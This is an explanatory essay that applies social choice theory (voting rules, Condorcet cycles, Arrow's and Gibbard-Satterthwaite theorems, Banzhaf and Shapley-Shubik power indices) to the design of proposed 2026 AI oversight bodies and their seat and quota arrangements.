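# Fair procedures for aggregating stakeholder preferences in AI oversight bodies

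## Shared AI oversight bodies and the problem of combining their members' preferences

An AI oversight body is a standing body in which AI developers, government regulators and others jointly decide rules for the developers. Its members want different things, but it has to produce one rule. A company with a finished model would like to release it soon, a regulator who worries about cyberattacks would like long tests first, and an outside researcher may care mostly about whether the tests are valid. Social choice theory studies how groups turn many preferences into one decision, and the trade-offs that any method of doing so involves. The Marquis de Condorcet worked on the question in France in the 1780s, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the field its modern form around 1950.

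In 2026, companies and officials began to design AI oversight bodies of roughly this kind. The question is still partly hypothetical, but their plans give a fair idea of what the members would have to vote on.

### The designs of 2026

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, started the current discussion on 14 July 2026 when he published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The plan calls for a US standards body for "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulator funded by the US brokerage industry and supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

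The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold, and any organisation whose model clears it would count as a "Frontier Lab". Frontier Labs would submit new models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, and testers would check for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them would become a condition of release in the US market. The body would revise the tests often, perhaps every quarter, and could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the situation became serious enough. Startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

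In the essay, Hassabis says only that the board should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. He does not say whether the labs, which would probably provide most of the funding, would also get seats, though Fortune (2026) says they presumably would. He also does not specify how many seats each group would have or how the board would vote.

Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. That version stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*,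 an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

According to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI said in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, and that the idea came from the Hassabis proposal. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before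 release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers it would have.

In September, the working group was still arguing over whether the Authority should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It had discussed well-known candidates for the top posts, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet contacted all of them. The membership rules were also unsettled. According to 李, the working group expected the first round of evaluations to exclude Meta and many developers of open models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. A developer could therefore become subject to rules it had no part in writing. By early December 2026, the three companies had apparently announced neither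 a launch nor a board.

The White House took a lighter route with a voluntary accord, which President Trump and leaders of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed on 29 September. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing". Each company promises internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a committee of its own board to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that, according to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

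The accord sets up no joint body, so the companies have nothing to vote on together. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole enterprise. On 4 October he named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will head it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It is unclear whether this force is the committee he suggested.

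The public debate about these plans has mostly concerned money, access and independence. The Council on Foreign Relations article lists five unresolved questions for a FINRA-style regulator: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. The first partly concerns who sits on the board (at FINRA, public governors outnumber industry governors). None concerns how board members who disagree reach a decision. The procedure they use can determine the outcome, as a small example shows.

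### What the members would vote on

Such a board sometimes has to choose a number on a scale, such as how many days of testing to require before release or what benchmark score makes a model "frontier". Other decisions are yes or no, such as whether a model passed testing, whether a firm qualifies as an auditor, or whether the labs should slow down. Sometimes the board has to pick one of several texts, as when members bring rival drafts of a rule on reporting incidents.

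The form of the question affects how hard it is to decide well. For a yes-or-no question, majority voting is difficult to improve on. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that always produces a result (counting a tie as one), treats all voters alike, treats both answers alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. When the options are numbers, they have an order that everyone recognises. Thirty days lies between 7 and 90, whatever one thinks of testing. This order prevents many problems, but rival texts often lack one.

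Yes-or-no questions can also have a third answer. A board deciding whether a model should pass can often test it for another month instead, and once somebody proposes that, the board is choosing among three options and May's result no longer applies.

### An eleven-seat board

Suppose an eleven-seat board has four seats for labs, three for independent experts and four for regulators. It must decide whether every frontier model has to undergo 7, 30 or 90 days of testing before release. The members rank the three options as follows.

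| Group | Seats | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | 4 | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Independent experts | 3 | 30 days | 90 days | 7 days |
| Regulators | 4 | 90 days | 30 days | 7 days |

The board is a simplified example, since real labs disagree with each other and so do real regulators. But its balance of votes is realistic, in that no group has the six votes needed for a majority, while any two groups together do.

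In this field, a member's preference is its ranking of the options from best to worst. The ranking describes what the member wants, which may differ from what it writes on the ballot. It doesn't show how strongly the member prefers one option to another, so the labs' ranking is the same whether 90 days would be a nuisance to them or would ruin a product.

If the members vote on the options two at a time, 30 days beats both alternatives by 7 to 4. The experts and regulators prefer it to 7 days, and the experts and labs prefer it to 90 days. This makes 30 days a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, although only three of the eleven members like it best.

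With so few first choices, 30 days can lose under some ordinary voting rules. A voting rule is a fixed method for turning the members' reported preferences into one decision. If each member names a single favourite, 7 days and 90 days tie with four votes each and 30 days comes last with three. If the board then holds an instant runoff, it eliminates the last-placed option and passes its supporters' votes to their second choice. The three experts' votes go to 90 days, which wins by 7 to 4. If the board instead averages the eleven favourites, it gets (4 × 7 + 3 × 30 + 4 × 90) / 11, or about 43 days, which no member chose.

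The same eleven rankings produced 30 days, 90 days, 43 days or a tie, depending on the procedure. The difference between 30 and 90 days is two months in a lab's release schedule. Thirty days arguably best reflects the board's preferences, since a majority would prefer it to either alternative, but a board whose charter requires an instant runoff would still get 90 days from these rankings.

Rules also differ in whether they are strategy-proof, meaning that no member can ever gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the other members do. The runoff is not strategy-proof. If one lab expects 90 days to win and falsely ranks 30 days first, then 30 days and 90 days have four first places each and 7 days has three. 7 days drops out, the votes of the other three labs pass to 30 days, and 30 days wins by 7 to 4. The lab that misreported gets its second choice instead of its worst outcome. Nearly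 every rule for three or more options has the same weakness when members may hold any preferences at all.

Participation is a more modest requirement, which a rule satisfies if no member ever does better by abstaining than by voting honestly. Several well-known rules fail it, including instant runoff. The no-show paradox occurs when a member or a group of like-minded members gets a better result by not voting.

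### When the majority goes in a circle

It would be natural to conclude that the board should just adopt the Condorcet winner. The trouble is that there may not be one.

Suppose the same board must decide who audits the labs' safety work, and it has three drafts. Draft A lets each lab hire an auditor from a certified list, Draft B has the board assign the auditors, and Draft C has the government send its own examiners. The labs, experts and regulators rank these drafts differently, and each ranking is reasonable. The labs rank them A, B, C. The experts rank them B, C, A because they trust the board's choice most and the labs' choice least. The regulators rank them C, A, B because they want their own examiners but, failing that, would rather have each lab clearly answerable for its own auditor than see a rival inspectorate develop.

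The labs and regulators prefer draft A to draft B, so A wins that vote 8 to 3. The labs and experts prefer B to C, so B wins 7 to 4. The experts and regulators prefer C to A, so C wins 7 to 4. Whichever draft the board adopts, at least seven of its eleven members would have preferred the same alternative. Each member's own ranking is consistent, and the cycle arises only when majority voting combines the rankings. Condorcet described this phenomenon in 1785.

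In practice, the board would vote on the drafts in some order and then stop. If it votes on A against B first and then sets the winner against C, it ends up with C. If it starts with B against C and then sets the winner against A, it ends up with A. When people say that majority voting fails to give an answer in a cycle, they mean that the result depends on the order of the votes, so whoever writes the agenda can choose it.

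If eleven board members ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur in roughly 8 percent of votes. That figure is a poor guide for a board whose members vote in blocs, because the result then depends on whether the blocs' rankings combine to form a cycle. On some subjects they will never do so, and on others they may do so every time the subject comes up.

Arrow asked whether another rule could avoid the problem. His theorem, published in 1951, covers rules that accept every possible set of rankings of three or more options by a finite group of members, and turn each set into one complete collective ranking without cycles. Suppose such a rule ranks X above Y whenever every member does, and its ranking of X against Y depends only on how the members rank those two. Then one member is a dictator, meaning that the collective ranking always follows that member's strict preferences.

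The theorem holds only under its conditions, and the first of them, that the rule must handle every possible set of rankings, is often more than a board needs. It therefore doesn't show that fair group decisions are impossible, though people sometimes read it that way. In the testing-period question, for example, all eleven members have single-peaked preferences: the options lie on a line, each member has one best point on it, and each likes options less the further they lie from that point on either side. No member ranks 30 days as the worst of the three options. A three-way cycle requires every option to be some member's worst, as every draft is for some group in the auditing question. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that there is always a Condorcet winner when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. This result is useful to a body that mostly decides numbers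 of days and threshold scores, but it doesn't help with drafting texts.

Another way out is to drop the condition that only members' views of X and Y may affect how the board ranks X against Y. Many respectable voting rules do this. Suppose the board scores the audit drafts using the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, which here gives a draft two points for each first place and one for each second. Draft A gets 12 points, C gets 11 and B gets 10, so A wins and there is no longer a cycle. However, whether A beats C now depends on whether B is on the ballot, and someone may have the power to remove B.

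### Three ways to withdraw

Suppose the experts wrote Draft B. It came last in the points count, and A, which the experts like least, won. If they withdraw B before the vote, only A and C remain, and C wins by 7 to 4. The experts get their second choice instead of their third by withdrawing a draft that would have lost anyway, and they still keep all their seats and cast all their votes.

Withdrawing a proposal in this way differs from abstaining, which means staying away from a vote while remaining a member bound by the result. Suppose the board is again choosing a testing period and adopts the Condorcet winner. If one lab abstains, 30 days still beats 90 by 6 votes to 4. If all four labs abstain, the remaining seven members prefer 90 days to 30 by 4 votes to 3. The labs then get 90 days, their worst outcome, when they would have got 30 by attending and voting honestly.

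Exit means leaving the body, so that its decisions no longer bind the leaver. If the four labs resign before the vote instead of boycotting it, the board still chooses 90 days by 4 to 3, but the rule applies to no lab. Under a boycott, the labs would have to do 60 extra days of testing. News reports tend to use "walked out" for both, and drafters who confuse the two will write a charter that guards against the wrong one.

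The value of exit to a lab depends on its outside option, meaning what it would have if it left or never joined. The plans of 2026 differ greatly in the outside option they leave. In the first, voluntary phase of the Hassabis scheme, a lab that stays away can release its model whenever it likes. In the later phase, the same lab could not release a frontier model in the United States without passing the tests, so it would still face the body's rules after giving up any say in them. A lab that signed the White House accord but declines to join the Standards Authority could still point to the accord's promises of its own controls, an outside auditor and a committee of its own directors. A lab that expects to lose votes on a shared board may prefer that arrangement to joining.

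## Who gets a vote and how much it counts

The eleven-seat board gives four of its votes to the companies it regulates. Some critics of the 2026 plans would give companies no votes. Others would let them vote but arrange the seats so that they can't win on their own. Either way, someone has to decide how many votes each member gets and how many are needed to pass a decision. A small change in those numbers can leave a member with a seat but no influence.

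### Should the labs vote?

Supporters of giving companies a vote usually cite their expertise first. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier models, and it cites the use of industry expertise as one advantage of FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations article expresses much more concern about industry influence, but also says that the people able to test these models increasingly work for private companies.

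This is a good reason to listen to the labs, but a weaker reason to let them vote. Under Hassabis's published plan, the standards body would write its first tests in consultation with the labs. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, because a lab that knows the test can tune its model to pass. Companies can also shape rules without voting on them. No firm has a vote in the European Union's legislature, yet Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, claims that the EU's AI Act copied, almost intact, the safety procedures that firms had already built for themselves.

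The other argument for giving labs a vote is about compliance. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a self-regulator's rules would bind every frontier developer, which gives each of them a reason to help write the rules. A lab that voted on a rule may also find it harder to denounce the rule afterwards. How much this matters depends on whether the lab can refuse to take part. While testing is voluntary, the oversight body may have to offer a lab a vote to keep it involved, but that is no longer necessary once the law makes passing the tests a condition of release.

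Critics of company votes argue that companies have a conflict of interest, and they often cite FINRA's record. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, collects several complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA did not apply its "restricted" label for high-risk brokers to any firm in the first year it could. SLCG analysed public records and identified at least 13 firms that it thought should have received the label.

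SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it is not a neutral judge. The record is also hard to use against company votes in particular, because the industry both funds FINRA and holds seats on its board, where public governors outnumber industry governors. If FINRA is too lenient, the cause could be the funding, the votes or something else. The record does suggest that outnumbering the industry on the board isn't enough to prevent leniency.

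Smaller companies worry instead that the biggest labs will write rules that hurt their competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, AFP reported. Gomez said that everyone accepts the need for guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. The scheme in the Lawfare article would do little to reassure him, because foreign AI firms would have to follow the self-regulator's rules without having votes or board seats.

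These two conflicts of interest can push the rules in opposite directions. A lab may want short tests for its own models, but it may also welcome paperwork that a startup can't afford. A board that guards only against lenient rules could miss the second problem.

### Seats for the public

FINRA lets firms vote but tries to keep them in the minority. Its by-laws, in the section *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, require more public governors than industry governors on a board of 16 to 25. Of the board's 22 current seats, 11 are for public governors, 10 are for industry governors and one is for the chief executive. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer.

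The public governors hold 11 of the 22 seats, so if everyone votes, they need the chief executive or someone from the industry to reach a majority of 12. Another Lawfare article describes the Securities and Exchange Commission as requiring a majority of directors independent of the industry, and the present board meets that standard only if the chief executive counts as independent. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board can have up to 25 members, with the number of industry seats staying at 10. Adding one public governor would give the public governors 12 of 23 seats, a majority on their own.

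The industry seats also give smaller firms some protection. Firms elect seven of the ten industry governors by size, with small firms choosing three, mid-size firms one and large firms three. An AI body could also reserve seats for smaller developers, which would partly answer Gomez. None of this guarantees that public governors will see things differently from the industry, a weakness that PIABA, which represents investors' lawyers, stresses in its *FINRA Governance Review*.

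Companies no longer sit on the board that writes international accounting standards. According to Gadinis, professional bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for about 25 years. The Securities and Exchange Commission then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001 the members of a new board worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

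The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further and proposes that no AI company's money fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. The article also proposes reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. It doesn't identify a neutral source of funding, which seems a serious gap given how much testing frontier models costs.

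A board could also involve the public directly through a citizens' panel. Organisers select ordinary people by lottery, adjust the selection so that the group resembles the population, and give it time to question experts before it votes. Such a panel might give the board more specific guidance than a poll. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, but that result is little help in choosing between 30 and 90 days of testing. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, with 99 members selected this way and a chair, recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters removed the ban in a 2018 referendum.

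The Irish assembly only advised, and parliament and the voters made the decision. A panel on AI could also advise the board, or it could fill a few seats on the board and vote. It would be well suited to questions about how much delay people will accept for a given gain in safety, but poorly suited to judging whether a particular test for biological weapons skills works, and some of the evidence on that question would probably be secret.

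### Equal votes, weighted votes and chambers

Once a body has chosen its members, the simplest rule is to give each member one vote, as the UN General Assembly does. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports that powerful states expected to lose votes there, so they made sure the Assembly's resolutions would not be binding. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the overview a rough note and says that much of the information came from conversations with language models, so its details deserve some caution.

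Equal votes also make the membership list very important, because adding members can shift power without any change to the voting rule. If three more labs qualify as frontier developers and each receives a seat on the 11-seat board, the labs go from four votes out of 11 to seven out of 14.

The International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labour standards, avoids this by fixing each group's share. Every member country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the annual conference. Each delegate votes individually, and a new convention needs two thirds of the votes cast. Governments have half the votes, so even if they all vote together, they need a third of the other delegates. Employers, with a quarter of the votes, can vote on the rules that will bind them but can't block a convention that everyone else supports.

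The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives its members unequal votes. Each country has a small number of basic votes, which together make up about 5 percent of the total, and further votes in proportion to its quota, which is roughly its financial stake in the Fund. Members negotiate the quotas, guided by a formula based on the size of a country's economy, its openness, the variability of its foreign receipts, and its reserves.

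The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund. Amendments and quota changes need 85 percent, so the United States is the only country that can block them alone. According to the Forethought overview, this requirement is blocking changes to the quotas, which makes an outdated distribution of votes hard to fix.

An AI body that weighted votes as the IMF does would need something to base the weights on. Commodity organisations can use exports and imports, which are easy to measure. The obvious candidates in AI are computing power, revenue and contributions to the body's budget, but each would give most of the votes to the largest labs. Weighting by population would make sense only for governments.

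A third method is to divide the members into chambers and require each chamber to agree. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from responsibly managed forests, has an economic, a social and an environmental chamber, and a motion needs a majority in all three. Each chamber has a third of the votes however many members it has, so timber companies can't gain voting power by joining in large numbers. Within each chamber, the votes are split equally between members from richer countries and members from poorer ones.

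The drawback of this protection is that small groups can block decisions. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, has a 36-member council with four chambers. Three have four members each: large consumers of the minerals, large investors in mining and exporters. The fourth contains 24 developing countries. A substantive decision needs two thirds of the whole council and at least a tie in every chamber, so three investor countries can block something that the other 33 members want. According to the Forethought overview, the United States wanted weighted votes and refused to join even with this protection.

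If the eleven-seat board voted in chambers, at least three labs, two experts and three regulators would have to agree. In the vote on testing periods they never would, so the existing rule would stay in force. The labs oppose any increase from 7 days, the regulators oppose any reduction from 90, and no change from 30 days would suit everyone.

A company can also have a seat without much voting power. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, gives vaccine makers a place on its board, but donor governments and developing countries have five seats each. That seems a reasonable compromise for a body that needs to hear from manufacturers regularly without letting them control its budget.

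### How many votes should a decision need?

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes analysed this choice for international organisations in 2014, and the Forethought overview summarises their argument. As the quota rises, decisions take more time and effort because more members have to agree. As the quota falls, a majority can more easily exploit the minority. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had set out the same trade-off for constitutions in 1962.

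With a quota of 6, any two groups on the eleven-seat board can pass measures that hurt the third. The experts and regulators could charge the labs for all the testing, or the labs and regulators could stop the experts from publishing test results. A quota of 8 prevents the first but not the second, because the labs and regulators have exactly eight votes between them.

Raising the quota can also change the outcome of the vote on testing periods. Thirty days beats each alternative by 7 to 4, so with a quota of 6 or 7 the board can move to 30 days from either 7 or 90. With a quota of 8 it can't move at all, because the proposal to change to 30 days gets only seven votes from either starting point.

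A high quota therefore favours whoever likes the existing rule, so the default matters at least as much as the quota. Suppose a model is ready for release and the quota is 8. If the lab may release it unless the board votes to stop it, the four labs can protect the release by voting together. If the lab needs the board's approval first, the four regulators can block the release. People who call a two-thirds or three-quarters rule "cautious" are often assuming the second arrangement, but under the first, such a rule makes safety measures harder to pass.

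Posner and Sykes predict that groups with similar members will choose lower quotas, because such members have less to fear from each other. A board of labs, experts and regulators is very mixed, so by this reasoning its members should demand a high quota before they join. They may later regret that choice. In a survey cited in the same overview, covering about 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations, delegates thought their organisations solved problems less well where decisions needed consensus. This evidence is a correlation based on opinions, and organisations with harder problems may well choose consensus more often.

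A charter can set different quotas for different decisions. The IMF requires 70 percent on some financial decisions and 85 percent on amendments. The EU's Council needs 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the population, to pass a proposal from the European Commission, but it takes at least four states to block one, so the three largest can't block a proposal by themselves. A similar minimum might suit an AI board on which two or three labs are much bigger than the rest.

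Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, used a voting quota that fell if a disagreement continued. The United States had most of the votes. If the members could not agree unanimously on any of 14 key matters, the United States needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote, which required some European support. After 60 days, on a shorter list of matters that included the budget and satellite launches, it needed only 8.5 points, which it could get without Europe. European members could delay these decisions and bargain over them, but they couldn't block them forever. A similar quota deserves more attention for testing rules, where a long deadlock can be dangerous.

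Quotas protect a minority in each vote separately. A low quota does not help a group that narrowly loses every vote, and spreading influence across many votes requires different methods.

### Measuring voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a very bad guide to its voting power, meaning how often its vote can change the result. In the European Economic Community of 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one, or 6 percent of the total. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes.

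John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, proposed a way to measure voting power in 1965 while studying a county board in New York. Lionel Penrose had found essentially the same measure in 1946. Banzhaf's method starts with every combination of members that has enough votes to pass a decision. A member is critical to a combination if the decision would fail without that member's votes. A member's Banzhaf index is the number of combinations in which that member is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

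An absolute version of the measure divides the number of times a member is critical by 2 to the power n − 1, where n is the number of members. This is the number of ways the others can vote yes or no. The result is the chance that the member decides the outcome if every other member votes at random.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed another index in 1954. If members join a coalition one at a time, the member whose arrival first gives it enough votes to win is pivotal. The Shapley-Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders of arrival in which a given member is pivotal. There are n! possible orders for n members, so there are six for three members.

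If each group on the eleven-seat board votes as a bloc, the blocs have 4, 3 and 4 votes. At a quota of 6, any two of the three groups (labs, experts and regulators) can pass a proposal. Each group is critical in two of the three pairs, and none is critical when all three agree, so each accounts for two of the six critical positions, or one third. On the other index, the group that arrives second is always pivotal. Each group comes second in two of the six orders, which also gives one third.

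At a quota of 8, the only winning coalitions are labs and regulators together, with or without the experts. Labs and regulators are critical in both winning coalitions, so each has half the power. The experts are critical in neither, so they have no power despite holding 27 percent of the votes.

| Quota | Groups that must agree | Labs' power | Experts' power | Regulators' power | Chance of passing if blocs vote at random |
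|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or 7 | Any two | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 8 | Labs and regulators | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 9, 10 or 11 | All three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/8 |

Both indices give the same shares here. The experts lose all their power when the quota rises from 7 to 8 and regain it when the quota rises to 9. Raising the quota to 8 to protect minorities would therefore remove the smallest group's influence. The last column matters too, because a group that wants new rules benefits less from holding a third of the power if the board rarely passes anything.

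By the same arithmetic, FINRA's chief executive would have as much voting power as its 10 industry governors combined if those governors and the 11 public governors each voted as a bloc and a motion needed 12 of 22 votes. The public bloc could win with either the industry bloc or the chief executive, but those two together would have only 11 votes. The Banzhaf index is therefore 3/5 for the public bloc and 1/5 for each of the others. With one more public governor, the public bloc could pass motions alone and would have all the power.

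These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that groups vote as blocs. The table shows no difference between quotas of 6 and 7, but if the three experts vote separately, a united group of labs can win with any two of them at a quota of 6 and needs all three at a quota of 7.

The indices also do not account for members' preferences. Political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis made this criticism of their use in the EU in the 1990s, and it applies here. With a quota of 6, the experts get their first choice in the vote on testing periods because their preference falls between those of the other two groups. That is far more influence than one third. On another question, their preference might be at one extreme and they might lose. The indices are most useful for checking a charter before anyone knows what its members will disagree about. A score of zero is especially informative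 because a member whose vote can never change the result has no influence, whatever the members' preferences are.

### Who would control "Intelsat for AGI"?

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a body with much more at stake than a testing rule. Governments would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought calls the project "Intelsat for AGI" and says many of the details are probably wrong. But unlike most proposals for AI bodies, this one includes vote shares, and they are specific enough to check.

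The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be allocated according to equity.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founding members together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
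| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

Companies could buy shares and receive profits but would have no votes. This is, at least formally, the strictest position in the dispute over company votes, although the project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. The United States has 52 percent of the vote, so it alone decides them, and it has all the power under both indices. Forethought openly accepts this, arguing that the United States would not join otherwise and that decisions would be quicker.

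Major decisions, including what values to build into the AI, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), need two thirds of the vote. The draft treaty adds others, such as which lab gets the contract and amendments to the treaty. If all 100 points of equity carry votes, the United States can block a major decision alone but needs another 14.67 points to pass one. The other eight founders have 15 points between them. If no other country helps, the United States therefore needs nearly all of those points, and any of the eight with more than a third of a point can block the decision.

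That safeguard is the only limit on the largest member, and it could fail if the shares companies buy, which carry no vote, are excluded from the total. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, 78 voting points would remain. The United States would hold 52 of them, exactly two thirds, and could make major decisions alone. If companies bought all 23 points, its share would be 67.5 percent.

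It could happen even sooner. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for member countries but not for non-members in good standing, which get a share of the profits, paid access to some of the models and other benefits. If the 10 points reserved for countries in good standing also carry no votes, companies need to buy only 12 points to bring the total down to 78. The project would also sell the last 23 points in stages. If unsold shares don't count, the United States would have at least 52 of 77 votes on the first day. Since treaty amendments are major decisions, it could use those votes to change the voting rules.

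Keeping the non-voting shares in the total would prevent this. The United States would still have 52 percent, and a major decision would still need 66.67 points from the members that can vote. Each share held by a company would then work like a permanent vote against, making major decisions harder to pass. A treaty would have to specify which method applies, and the draft doesn't.

Forethought's summary of the plan includes a second safeguard, which requires two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) to agree to a major decision. The draft treaty text omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the vote share.

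Under the founder condition, the United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders even if it had two thirds of the votes. Any four of them could block a major decision, however little equity they held. If companies own all 23 points on sale and those shares drop out of the total, the draft text gives the United States all the voting power on major decisions. Adding the founder condition reduces its share to 44 percent on the Shapley-Shubik index and 25 percent on the Banzhaf index. The results differ because the Shapley-Shubik index counts the orders in which founders could join a coalition, and the United States is pivotal when it joins sixth or later, which happens in four ninths of the possible orders. The Banzhaf index counts combinations of founders, and in many of these the United States has exactly five partners, each of whom is also critical.

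The founder condition matters even if every share carries a vote. Forethought would encourage China to join as a non-founding member. If China bought 15 of the 23 points, it and the United States would have 67 percent of the votes, and under the draft text they could decide when to deploy a superhuman AI even if all eight other founders objected. The founder condition would prevent this, but it would not let the eight make such a decision themselves, because they can't get two thirds of the votes without the United States.

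## Voting rules that reward honest votes

Under an instant runoff, one lab on the eleven-seat board could get a better result by falsely ranking 30 days first. If members may hold any preferences at all, every acceptable rule for three or more options sometimes rewards a false ballot. But there are acceptable rules that never do so for picking a number on a scale or answering a set of separate yes-or-no questions, and an AI oversight body would often face both tasks.

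### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved the negative result independently, in 1973 and 1975. They showed that no voting rule can meet all of the following conditions, which are listed here as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*:

- The rule accepts every possible combination of complete and consistent rankings.
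- It always picks exactly one winner.
- At least three options can win, given the right ballots.
- No member is a dictator, who always gets its favourite among the options that can win.
- The rule is strategy-proof.

Arrow's theorem covers rules that rank all the options, whereas the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that only pick a winner, which is usually all a board needs. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also doesn't require a rule to ignore other options when comparing X with Y. The Borda count avoids Arrow's theorem only by breaking that requirement, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to it.

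Suppose each board member votes for one testing period, the period with the most votes wins, and ties go to the longer period. If everyone votes honestly, 7 days and 90 days get four votes each, 30 days gets three, and 90 days wins. If two labs that prefer 7 days vote for 30 instead, 30 days wins with five votes, against four for 90 and two for 7, and those labs get their second choice instead of their last.

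A voting rule is strategy-proof if no single member can gain by lying, whatever preferences the members have. In this example, one lab can't gain by lying, because switching its vote to 30 days would only produce a tie with 90 days, which 90 wins. But the rule still isn't strategy-proof, because if one of the four labs really did like 30 days best, one other lab could switch its vote and make 30 days win by five votes to four.

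### Why the theorem holds

The proof first shows that, under a strategy-proof rule, if draft A wins and one member then changes its ranking without moving any draft from below A to above it, A must still win. If draft B won instead, a member could gain by lying. If the member originally ranked B above A, it would gain by submitting the new ranking in place of its honest one. If it originally ranked B below A, then B is also below A in the new ranking, and a member who honestly held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one.

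A similar argument shows that if every member prefers one draft to another, and the first is able to win, then the second can't.

In the example of the three auditing drafts, majority preferences formed a cycle. The labs rank the drafts A, B, C, the experts B, C, A, and the regulators C, A, B. Suppose that whenever the labs and experts all prefer one draft to another, the less preferred draft loses. Both groups prefer B to C, so C loses and the winner is A or B. If A wins, the labs have kept C from winning although the other seven members all prefer C to A. If B wins, the experts have kept A from winning although the other eight all prefer A to B.

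So one of the two groups has prevailed without the other. One can also show that a group able to do this for one pair of drafts can do it for every pair, however the others vote. Any group of two or more that can always get its way therefore contains a smaller group that can too. A unanimous board gets its way, so if we start with the whole board and keep dividing it, we eventually reach a single member who always gets their way and is therefore a dictator.

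The argument applies only when there are at least three options and members can hold the rankings that form the circle. The two main ways around it each remove one of these conditions.

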